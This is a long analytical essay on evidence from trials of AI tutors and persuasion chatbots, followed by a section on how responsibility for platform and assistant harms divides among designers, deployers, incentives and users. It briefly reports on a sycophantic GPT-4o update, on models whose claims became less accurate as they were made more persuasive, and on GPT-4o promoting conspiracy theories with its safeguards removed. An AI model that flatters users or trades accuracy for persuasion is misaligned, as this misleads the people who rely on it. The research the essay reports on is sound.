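People can protect a skill by practising without the AI, but designers can also try to build an assistant that gives people practice as they use it. Such an assistant supports learning if people can later do more without it than they otherwise could have. It supports reflection if people end up with views they have examined, meaning they know the main reasons for and against those views and would reconsider if their own reasons turned out to be wrong. People can examine a view and keep it, and a changed mind doesn't prove that someone has reflected.

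Assistants that hold back answers can avoid some of the harm that plain chatbots do to learning, but in ordinary schools most students hardly talk to them. Conversations with an AI can weaken even firmly held beliefs. This seems to happen mainly because the AI supplies facts, but an AI that supplies falsehoods can be just as persuasive.

### Hints, questions, opposing views and fading

If a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a plain chatbot would tell her that the answer is 5/6. A tutoring assistant might first give her a hint by asking whether a half and a third are pieces of the same size. It might also ask how she got the 5, because explaining her method could show her that she added the bottom numbers. If the assistant gradually gives less help, she gets a full worked solution to her first sum, only the first step of her third and no help with her sixth.

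An assistant for reflection more often presents the other side's view. For example, someone who wants help with a letter supporting rent control might first read the best case against it. All of these techniques add friction, meaning effort that a direct answer would spare the user. Their designers hope the effort itself benefits users.

### A plain chatbot against a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes practised maths in four 90-minute sessions. Some students had only their textbooks and notes, others had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had a tutor with guardrails, which gave hints. Everyone then took an exam without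 AI.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with textbook only | Exam grades, compared with textbook only |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Edutopia reports that a third of students' interactions with the plain chatbot were some version of "What is the answer?" This fits the evidence in the last section that direct answers can replace practice. But the guarded tutor didn't improve exam results either, although students did more than twice as well with it during practice. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would overestimate how much it helped students learn.

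The two versions also differed in the information they were given. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that the guarded tutor's instructions contained the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The plain chatbot had to work out the answers itself, and GPT-4 often made errors in maths at the time. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the protection came from the hints and how much from better information.

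### Two years of Khanmigo in Tennessee

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit organisation that offers online lessons and exercises. It asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who are behind in maths attend small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in most schools used other practice software.

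Pupils in the chosen grades gained an average of about 0.06 SD more per school year, and 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised more. The two-year average is significant only at the 10% level, but the second-year result meets the usual threshold. Human tutoring programmes raise results by about 0.3 SD on average, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per pupil a year, while Khan Academy's licence costs about $15.

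The AI may have contributed little to these gains. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated that an hour of practice produced a gain of 0.0047 SD on average and 0.0086 SD in the most efficient classrooms. Pupils in the second year of the trial practised for 10.8 hours, which at those rates would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD without AI. The actual gain was 0.084 SD.

Records of pupils' messages suggest why. In the second year, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly brief:

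| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer and the like | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

A pupil who replies with only a number may not be bored, since a tutor that asks questions will get short answers. Still, only about one message in seven contained any of the pupil's own mathematical thinking.

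Sal Khan's *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* focuses on a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect on a pupil who took part for the whole second year. Khan prefers this figure because many pupils caught up and left the remedial sessions. The figure is reasonable for the programme, but it isn't evidence for the AI tutor. Khan Academy doesn't seem to dispute this, as its *Learning in the Open* describes practice as more important than any single feature, including AI.

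### A university trial with lower grades

Liu, Sweet and colleagues report the most worrying result in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. In autumn 2025, they studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland, and randomly chose half of the instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. Among sections of the same course, students with access got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. They also took part in far fewer online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, a difference of 0.90 SD. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their families to go to university.

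The estimated fall in grades across all courses was 0.29 SD, which seems too large for the assistant to have caused, because few students used it. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access ever used it, and about 40% of those used it once. If the harm came only from using the assistant, users' grades would have had to fall by an average of about 1.9 SD (0.29 ÷ 0.15), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 3%.

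The assistant might have affected students who never opened it, for instance if their instructors changed how they taught. But the difference may also reflect how strictly instructors marked, which affects grades, and how many quizzes and discussions they set, which affects online participation. With only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict markers in one could create a large gap in grades. The estimate for all courses was significant only at the 10% level.

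The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring. Instructors could choose between a default mode that gave direct answers and one that guided students towards them. Only two instructors ended the term with the guiding mode on. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. The low use is better established than the fall in grades, and it resembles what happened with Khanmigo.

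### Why the results conflict

Some trials have had much better results. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) reports a trial in which Harvard students took one physics lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-designed class. Oreopoulos and Low report that learning gains were roughly twice as large with the AI tutor as in the class. They also describe a trial in eleven Ghanaian schools where two sessions a week with a maths tutor on WhatsApp raised results by about 0.36 standard deviations.

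One explanation is that these trials made sure the conversation took place. A tutor helps only the students who use it, so its average effect depends on how much it helps them and how many of them there are. If a tutor raises its users' results by 0.3 SD but only 15% of students use it, the average rises by 0.045 SD, which is too small for most trials to detect. Students in Maryland and Tennessee had to decide to ask for help, whereas the school in Ghana set aside time for the conversation.

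Trials also compare the AI with different alternatives. A student who would otherwise have only a textbook has more to gain than one who already has good practice software, as many pupils in the Tennessee comparison grades did. The timing of the test matters too, because students can score better straight after a lesson than a week later.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect for Stanford's AI Hub for Education in November 2026. They conclude that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects. This could explain why Bastani and colleagues found harm from a plain chatbot while Contractor and Reyes found a benefit, but students mostly chose for themselves how to use the AI.

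Designing an AI assistant as a tutor doesn't guarantee that students learn more from it. Walker and colleagues describe a German trial in which 241 pupils learned about as much from standard ChatGPT as from versions that added prompts about study strategies or the usefulness of the subject. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled results from many studies and found that the platform, the type of task and the length of the course didn't significantly explain why the results differed. These categories may be too broad, since two students doing the same task on the same platform can use it in opposite ways.

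Only five of the review's studies of AI for students took place in American schools, and none shows whether gains last beyond the short term. A school that buys an AI tutor today therefore can't tell from the review whether its students will make lasting gains, and it would benefit from comparing them with a group that doesn't use the tutor.

### Conversations that weaken conspiracy beliefs

The best-known evidence on reflection comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), which studied beliefs that many people had thought immune to argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked to the model about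 an unrelated topic.

People's belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true and none to be false. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect when they told people they were talking to a human expert, so a special trust in machines doesn't explain the result.

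*Just the facts* (2025), a further experiment by Costello and colleagues, varied the AI's instructions. The conversations worked under most variations, but they had little effect when the AI had to persuade people without facts or evidence. This counts against the idea that people were persuaded because the chatbot was polite or patient. It suggests that many of them had never seen a detailed answer to the evidence they found convincing.

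### Reasoning or a flow of claims

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that were trying to persuade them. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims. Tailoring arguments to the person made much less difference. Someone who changes their mind after hearing many factual claims may have reasoned about them, but may also have given way because they couldn't keep up.

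The changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on giving information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In a conversation with 25 claims, that would mean nine or ten inaccurate ones instead of five or six, and hardly anyone could check all 25 in ten minutes.

It can still be reasonable to change one's mind after hearing many facts from a source that is usually right, as people do with doctors and encyclopaedias. To test whether people are weighing the evidence, it is better to check if true claims persuade them more than false ones.

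In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. With its safeguards removed, the model was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants rated the AI more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. But when the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies.

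The truth therefore has an advantage, but it seems to come mainly from the assistant's honesty rather than from people's ability to spot a bad argument during the conversation. The people who gave up conspiracy theories in 2024 benefited by ending up with more accurate beliefs, but it is less certain that they had examined those beliefs. Researchers could test this by asking people a month later to explain the strongest evidence on each side, or by including a weak argument in the conversation to see whether anyone objects.

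The usefulness of an assistant that gives both sides depends less on whether its own conclusion is right. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people's decisions moved closer together even with a sycophantic chatbot, probably because they heard some points from the other side. Another approach is to have people answer a question before consulting the AI. In a small trial reported by Walker and colleagues, students who had to do this rated the AI as less credible than did students who could use it freely. That is an improvement only if the students with free access trusted the AI too much, which the credibility ratings can't show.

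### An AI that writes the common ground

Reflection can also take place in groups. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator at Google DeepMind and tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK. It works in several steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
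2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated election among these rankings picks the winner.
4. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised one.

This AI mediator writes new text to fit the group, whereas a bridging feed can only promote existing posts. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than a professional mediator.

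The revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms, which makes it less likely that the minority was just giving in. But people can agree on a statement because it is vague. Everyone might accept "The voting age should reflect young people's maturity" and still disagree about what the age should be. The members also never talked to one another directly, so they may have learned what the others think without getting better at discussing it. This process would help an assembly that has to produce a joint recommendation more than a family that has to go on living together.

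### Whether people will accept helpful friction

Trials in schools suggest that people avoid friction when they can. Chalkbeat reports that many pupils tried to get Khanmigo to tell them the answers. LA School Report found that pupils in two other American districts used an AI reading tutor for about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, instead of completing two half-hour sessions as intended. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) explains that this was too little use to tell whether the tutor works.

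Making a tutor easier to reach may not be enough. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically soon after the exercise page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. In the study of the reading tutor, assigning human tutors to encourage pupils increased use but didn't raise achievement.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths website whose AI tutor can talk aloud through a cartoon version of the pupil's own teacher. Half of 6,000 pupils in Arizona solved at least two problems a week on it, and they did better in maths than similar pupils who used it less. The study wasn't randomised, so they may have done better because they were keener, and only 6% of pupils used Goblins for as much as half an hour a week. The study does suggest that pupils will use a tutor more if their teacher sets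 the problems and they don't have to type.

People don't always dislike being made to think. In a two-week trial that Walker and colleagues describe, 134 university students discussed their social dilemmas every day with an AI companion or wrote about them in a journal. The companion that affirmed students improved their positive feelings the most, but the one that asked empathic questions reduced negative feelings the most and had the broadest benefits. But people in the experiments on flattery were less satisfied with assistants that put accuracy first or criticised them, so questions may be easier to accept than judgements.

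A more basic objection is that the friction may not help. Several experiments have compared assistants that hold something back with ones that give help freely:

| Students | What they had to do without at first | Learning, compared with freer help |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school students | The answer, in place of which they got hints | Better |
| Spanish university students | The AI, until a program decided to allow it | Better, but no better than with no AI |
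| 199 American college students | The answer, until they had worked through encouragement and hints | Worse |
| 334 university students revising for an exam | The AI, until they had read the text alone | Worse |

In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) found that access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD overall. Students who could use the tutor from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to read first. Cao and colleagues found that American students learned more when GPT-5 immediately gave them the correct answer with an explanation than when it gave them hints first. Students who got hints first reported more mental effort and felt more independent, but the extra effort does not seem to have helped them learn.

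Perhaps friction helps when it leaves people to do something they can nearly do already. The chess experiment in the last section fits this idea, since asking for help did most harm when a position was hard but within the student's ability. A pupil who can add fractions with a little thought loses practice if the assistant adds them for her. But if a student is stuck on the second page of a textbook because the author's meaning is unclear to him, trying harder won't help, and the confusion may make the next ten pages hard to follow. This explanation fits the table reasonably well, but none of these experiments was designed to test it.

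Requiring people to show what they can do might work better than withholding help. Walker and colleagues report an experiment that added an AI tutor to maths software in an American middle school. Pupils made a significant gain on the material they had practised only if they also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. They could get as much explanation as they wanted, but copying one answer wasn't enough to move on. Even then, the researchers found no significant overall improvement on a later test.

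The best tutor for a willing student may not be the best one for a school if fewer pupils use it. For example, if a strict tutor raises its users' results by 0.2 SD and 20% of pupils use it, the average gain across all pupils is 0.04 SD. A tutor that gives more help and raises results by only 0.1 SD would produce an average gain of 0.06 SD if 60% of pupils used it. Pupils who give up on the strict tutor may also turn to an ordinary chatbot, which will do the exercise for them.

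### An adult who just wants the answer

A man asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula that totals his invoices by month. The assistant could give him the formula but instead asks him what the first step might be. He hasn't asked for a lesson and may have a meeting in twenty minutes. A teacher can hold back an answer because the pupil is there to learn and the school has some authority over how, but an assistant has no such authority over an adult doing his accounts.

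The assistant should give him the formula. Adding a sentence on how it works would not slow him down, and the experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that an answer with an explanation can teach at least as much as a series of hints. If he comes back every month with the same question, the assistant could offer once to show him how to write the formula himself, and drop the subject if he says no.

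The case changes if he is taking a bookkeeping course and has switched on a study mode that gives only hints. At eleven at night he is tired and asks for the answer to an exercise. This conflicts with his earlier wish, as can happen with the time limits people set on their phones. The earlier wish deserves some weight because he chose the mode knowing he would be tempted. The assistant might remind him of this and offer one more hint, then give him the answer if he asks again. A mode he couldn't override would be safer for his learning, but he would probably stop using it, and some nights he will have a good reason to ask for the answer.

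In any mode, the assistant shouldn't pretend not to know the answer, because a learner who thinks no help is available can't decide sensibly whether to keep trying. A study mode also shouldn't apply to everything the learner types. If they interrupt an exercise to ask how many of their blood pressure tablets they can safely take, the assistant should answer directly or tell them whom to call for an answer.

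Requests for a verdict are harder for an assistant to handle, such as when a user asks whether he should leave his job to become a bookkeeper and wants only a yes or a no. Always responding by asking what he thinks would be evasive, and he might reasonably go elsewhere. But a bare "yes" would invite him to adopt a view he hasn't examined, on a matter he understands better than the assistant does. The assistant could briefly say which way it leans and name the fact that would most change its answer, such as whether he has six months' savings, leaving him free to ignore it.

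## How responsibility divides among designers, deployers, incentives and users

The company that builds an AI assistant's study mode decides whether students can override it, the school decides whether to switch it on, and the student decides whether to press for the answer. If the student learns nothing all year, it is hard to say who is responsible, partly because "responsible" can mean causing an outcome, being able to change it, or being to blame for it.

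Suppose an engineer raises the weight on replies in a feed's formula because a test shows that people come back more often. More insults spread as a result, which nobody had thought to measure, and she then leaves for another job. She helped cause the problem but can no longer do anything about it. Her successor, who had no part in it, could lower the weight in an afternoon. Whether either of them is to blame depends on what they knew or could easily have found out, and on what they would have had to give up. The engineer is more to blame if a colleague had warned her. Her successor comes to share the blame if he reads complaints for a year and leaves the weight alone.

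### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" in 1980 for cases in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody seems responsible for it. He was writing about government officials, but large technology companies have the same problem.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore effects because they are too small for any one person to notice. If a hundred teams at a video app each make one change that adds six seconds to the average user's day, the changes together add ten minutes. Each team can say that its own change hurt no one, because nobody would notice six seconds. That excuse is weak even for a single team. If the app has 100 million users, six seconds from each of them comes to about 19 years of viewing every day. If only a tenth of that viewing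 is unwanted, one team's change wastes almost two years a day.

Another common excuse is that somebody else would have done it anyway. A teenager may have two video apps that both send notifications at midnight, either of which is enough to keep her awake. If only one company stops, the other's notifications still keep her awake. Asking what would have happened if one company had acted differently would therefore clear them both, although she would sleep if both stopped. In such cases we also have to ask what the companies could have done together, and whether each was willing to do its part.

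Several parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm, as two drivers can be if they race each other and hit a pedestrian. Compensation is different, because a court has to decide how much of a fixed sum each party pays. People who think blame is divided in the same way will expect a company to become less guilty whenever it can point to a careless parent or a worse competitor.

### Designers

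Designers have the most power over the outcome, because one number in a ranking formula affects every user at once. An example comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked in 2021. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* reported that in 2017 Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. Staff warned that this could favour controversial posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and according to one document they were as active as before.

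In this case, changing the weight changed what people saw, Facebook had known about the problem for some time, and the fix caused no measurable drop in activity. Outsiders can't fully check the company's internal analyses, and those analyses don't show that users became less angry or less polarised. But Facebook can hardly claim that it had to choose between its users and its business. According to its former head of product, X also knew before changing its reply predictor that angry replies were bringing people more ragebait.

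What Meta knew was a central question in a federal trial that began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) describes the allegation that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite what its own researchers had found. The states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to mental health, while Meta defended its safety practices as among the best (Law360, *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*). A whistleblower then testified that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had ignored calls to prioritise children's safety (Law360, *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told*). Meta settled within days, so the court never decided whether these claims were true.

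Ignorance is a good excuse only if finding out would have been hard. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update without testing for sycophancy, although some of its testers had felt that something was off. A company that already runs A/B tests on return visits could ask the same users a week later whether they regret the time they spent, so if it never asks, it has chosen not to find out.

Designers' share of responsibility also depends on the harm. Ranking clearly affects how much outrage people see and how long they stay on a platform, so designers bear much of the responsibility for those effects. Switching ranking on or off for a few weeks has had no measurable effect on affective polarisation, so blaming designers for America's bitter politics goes well beyond the experimental evidence. Designers can contribute to loss of skill just by building an assistant that does exactly what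 its users ask.

### Deployers

A deployer decides where a system runs, who uses it and what instructions it gets. Often the designer and the deployer are the same company, as with Meta and Instagram. But many companies build products on a language model that somebody else trained, and the instructions they give it can matter as much as its training. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the same model under pressure usually ended up with the right answer when given some instructions and almost never did when given others.

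In a hypothetical case, three organisations license the same model. A companion app gives it a name and a memory, and tells it to say that it misses the user. A school has it give hints and shuts it off at nine in the evening. An insurer gives it to staff who write to customers. If a fifteen-year-old girl types that she has had a terrible day, the app might give her an hour of intimate conversation. The school's version might offer a kind sentence and suggest that she talk to a teacher. The designer made both replies possible, but the deployers were better placed to know that lonely fifteen-year-olds would be using the model. The insurer's staff may gradually lose the ability to write a difficult letter, mainly because the insurer pays them by the letter.

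Most deployers can't retrain a model, but they can rewrite its instructions easily, switch to another model or decide not to use one. They are therefore less responsible for a fault that comes from the training than for one that appears only under their own instructions. The designer is still partly responsible for what deployers predictably do, since it can refuse customers and forbid certain uses in its contracts.

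Deployers don't always use the power they have. In the University of Maryland trial, hardly any instructors kept the assistant in its guiding mode, though few students used the assistant anyway.

Schools can also sign that power away. *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) examines a settlement by the Breathitt County School District in Kentucky, one of more than 1,600 American districts that filed complaints against social media companies. The districts alleged that the companies knowingly designed addictive platforms, which harmed pupils' mental health and cost the schools money. Breathitt settled in May 2026, shortly before its trial. Boninger objects that its agreement with Google, which owns YouTube, entrenches Google's products in the district's schools and releases the company from responsibility for any future harm from those products.

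A district that accepts those terms gives up its right to sue over a company's products but keeps providing them to children. The right to sue was probably its best means of influencing how the company designs them. Boninger advises other districts to refuse such terms, which seems right because no school can know how next year's version of a product will affect its pupils.

### What advertising, subscriptions and growth targets reward

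Incentives can cause harm, and people can change them, but it makes no sense to blame an incentive. The blame belongs to the people who set the targets or could have refused them, such as executives, directors and investors.

An assistant funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it. Suppose it shows an ad every ten minutes and earns $25 per thousand views. Someone who talks to it for half an hour a day brings in $2.25 a month, and someone who talks for an hour brings in $4.50. If each paid a $20 monthly subscription instead, they would bring in the same revenue, but the second person would use more computing power. The most profitable subscriber would be someone who keeps paying but rarely uses the assistant.

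But subscribers also have to renew. If a warmer and more flattering personality kept the average subscriber for twelve months instead of ten, the company would earn another $40 per subscriber. Subscriptions therefore reward making the assistant hard to leave, which could be worse for someone prone to emotional dependence than the long conversations that advertising rewards. A company could also keep subscribers by making the assistant more useful, and its accounts wouldn't show which it had done.

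Removing advertising from an assistant wouldn't necessarily remove the pressure to bring people back, because growth targets can make return visits valuable before a company earns anything from them. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told staff in October that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, even though ChatGPT had no ads at the time.

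OpenAI began to show ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Stan's *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (2026) reports that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), by 31 August tens of thousands of advertisers were using the ad system, which was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. By October, the ads had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

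This is still a small business for a service of that size, at about a dollar a year per weekly user, or 40 ad views at $25 per thousand. Stan asks whether ads could bring in $100 billion by 2030. At the same price and with the same number of users, earning that much in a year would take 4,000 views per user, or about eleven a day. OpenAI could also raise its prices or find more users, so this isn't a forecast. But an ambitious revenue target could create pressure for longer conversations even if nobody at the company wanted them for their own sake.

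According to EconoTimes, one system writes ChatGPT's replies and a separate one selects ads. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, looks for matching ads and has a language model nominate candidates. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, adds that this system works out what the user intends over several turns and runs an auction. Keeping the systems separate prevents a slow ad from delaying a reply and should make it harder for advertisers to influence replies. But it doesn't change the company's interest in longer conversations, and each further turn gives the ad system more information.

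When OpenAI announced its plans for ads in January 2026, it said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It could still have a target for daily users, since people can come back every day for two minutes. Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay free of ads, partly because ads would give it a reason to optimise for engagement, but it still needs its subscribers to renew. Outsiders can't check either company's statement without knowing which measurements the company uses to choose between versions of its assistant.

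### Whether competition forces companies to optimise for engagement

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) makes the familiar argument that one company can't solve the problem alone because teenagers who run into a restriction on one app move to another. If so, a company that adds restrictions when others don't loses users without protecting them.

The two apps that send notifications at midnight can show when this argument works. Suppose each earns the following amounts, depending on what both do:

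| | Rival sends notifications | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| App sends notifications | 100 | 105 |
| App stops | 90 | 97 |

Each app earns more by sending notifications, whatever its rival does, so both send them and each earns 100. An app that stopped alone would lose 10, but if both stopped, each would lose only 3. Competition therefore accounts for 7 of the 10, and a rule binding both companies would remove that part of the loss.

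Even here, "forced" is too strong for a company that could stop alone and still earn 90. A company that failed to stop only because of its rivals would also have much less reason to oppose a rule that applied to all of them. The same reasoning applies to the students in a collective trap, who stay on a platform because their friends do, but a student has far less power than Meta to change the rules.

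How much a company loses by showing restraint depends on the change it makes. Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement in the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, and turning off autoplay cut the time people spent on Netflix. But competition is a poor excuse for leaving out some other changes. Facebook lost no measurable activity when it stopped rewarding angry reactions, use of X rose slightly with most of the prosocial feeds, and people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment didn't prefer a more sycophantic chatbot.

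In the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, only about half of the time that people saved with limits went to other apps on their phones. The share might be higher for a teenager who loses access to just one video app, because the limits in the experiment covered most of the big platforms at once.

Meta's settlement with the states, reached on 26 August 2026, makes some of its terms depend on what Meta's rivals do. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026), teenagers will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook for five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube adopt comparable terms, the limit will become 60 minutes on each platform for ten years. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that about $5 billion of the $17.1 billion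 total also depends on these rivals accepting similar restrictions and payments.

A conditional promise is a reasonable solution to the problem of the two apps, because it lets a company offer more restraint than it would risk alone. Meta also benefits if its rivals bear the same costs. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose specific rules on its competitors.

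TikTok settled with Alabama a month later, using some of the same wording. Alabama gets $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million, more than 60% of the total, if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. This gives Alabama a financial interest in their settling, whether or not the terms are good for children.

### What users can choose

Users cause some of the harm. They write the insults and reply to them, and on Bluesky a small group of participants produced most of the toxic engagement. Someone who posts a lie about a neighbour is to blame for the lie, even if a ranking algorithm shows it to a million people.

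There is also a good case for leaving adults to decide how they use feeds and assistants. People differ so much that any single limit would be wrong for many of them. In the 2020 experiment, many participants were content with how much they used their phones, and a strict rule for everyone would take something from them to help others. Adults can delete an app, pay for one that blocks it or switch to a chronological feed. It is disrespectful to treat them as victims if they have thought about their use and decided to stay.

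This argument is much weaker if people haven't really made a choice. Most of the X users whom Gauthier and colleagues recruited were on the default feed, but some of them may prefer it. The Netflix experiment is better evidence of inertia, because some of the people who planned to leave autoplay off hadn't turned it off until the researchers asked them to. They seem to have had it on only because it was the default. Others wanted autoplay back, so changing the default would have served some users and mildly annoyed the rest.

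Some controls also do very little. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky. TikTok had introduced a default prompt for teenagers who had used the app for 60 minutes. In its tests, average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The company judged the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in TikTok.

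The limits tested by Allcott and colleagues reduced use by 16%. The comparison is rough, because the participants were adults who had joined a study and had help setting their limits. Still, if a company knows its tool hardly changes anything, it can't cite the tool as evidence that people who keep scrolling must want to.

### Children and their parents

Children have a weaker claim than adults to make their own choices about these platforms, and they deserve less blame for bad ones. They have less practice at controlling themselves, and many started using the platforms before they could judge what that would involve. Parents can set limits, but they don't know what the companies' tests have found, and banning an app that the whole class uses may isolate the child.

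Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, told Bansal and Hendrix that the Meta settlement relies too much on parental controls and does too little about default algorithms. She is partly right. The settlement lets teenagers switch to a chronological feed, but if they behave like X users, most will keep the default. It also leaves infinite scroll in place. But several of its terms don't depend on parents or on teenagers' willpower. Meta has to hide like counts by default, block access from midnight to six, and interrupt continuous use after 15 minutes and again at 60 and 90. Teenagers can't turn off the daily limit.

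Protecting children also burdens adults, because a company has to work out who is a child. If 10 million of an app's 100 million users are teenagers and its age check is right 95% of the time for both teenagers and adults, the check would miss 500,000 teenagers and put teenage limits on 4.5 million adults. Almost a third of the accounts with those limits would then belong to adults. These adults could prove their age, but some would have to hand over an identity document. Meta has a year to introduce such checks and must meet set standards of accuracy.

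Nearly all the experiments on limits and ranking have involved adults, so it isn't clear how much a two-hour cap will help a fifteen-year-old. Under the settlement, an independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and internal documents and could find out. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects the states will have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. If so, parents and researchers might never learn whether the cap worked.

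### What courts and legislators have done

Courts and legislators have mostly held the company that runs the service responsible, but for different things:

| Case or law | Who | For what | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Los Angeles trial | Meta and YouTube | Negligence that harmed one young woman | $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages; both have appealed |
| The states against Meta | Meta | Allegedly addictive design and misleading the public | Settled for up to $17.1 billion and changes to its apps |
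| EU Digital Services Act | TikTok | Failing to assess and reduce the risks of its design | Preliminary finding in February 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Disclosure and the safety of vulnerable users | In force since January 2026 |

In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found in March that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in causing her harm. In California, a substantial factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. This standard helps address the problem of many hands in practice, because a company can't avoid liability just by showing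 that others also contributed.

Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects companies from responsibility for what other people post. KGM's lawyers therefore concentrated on design features such as autoplay. That approach suits cases about compulsive use better than cases about outrage. Autoplay can keep a child up late whatever the videos contain, but a feed that promotes insults causes harm through posts that users wrote. Lawyers for Meta and YouTube argued throughout the trial that even this case came too close to holding the companies responsible for users' posts. The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July.

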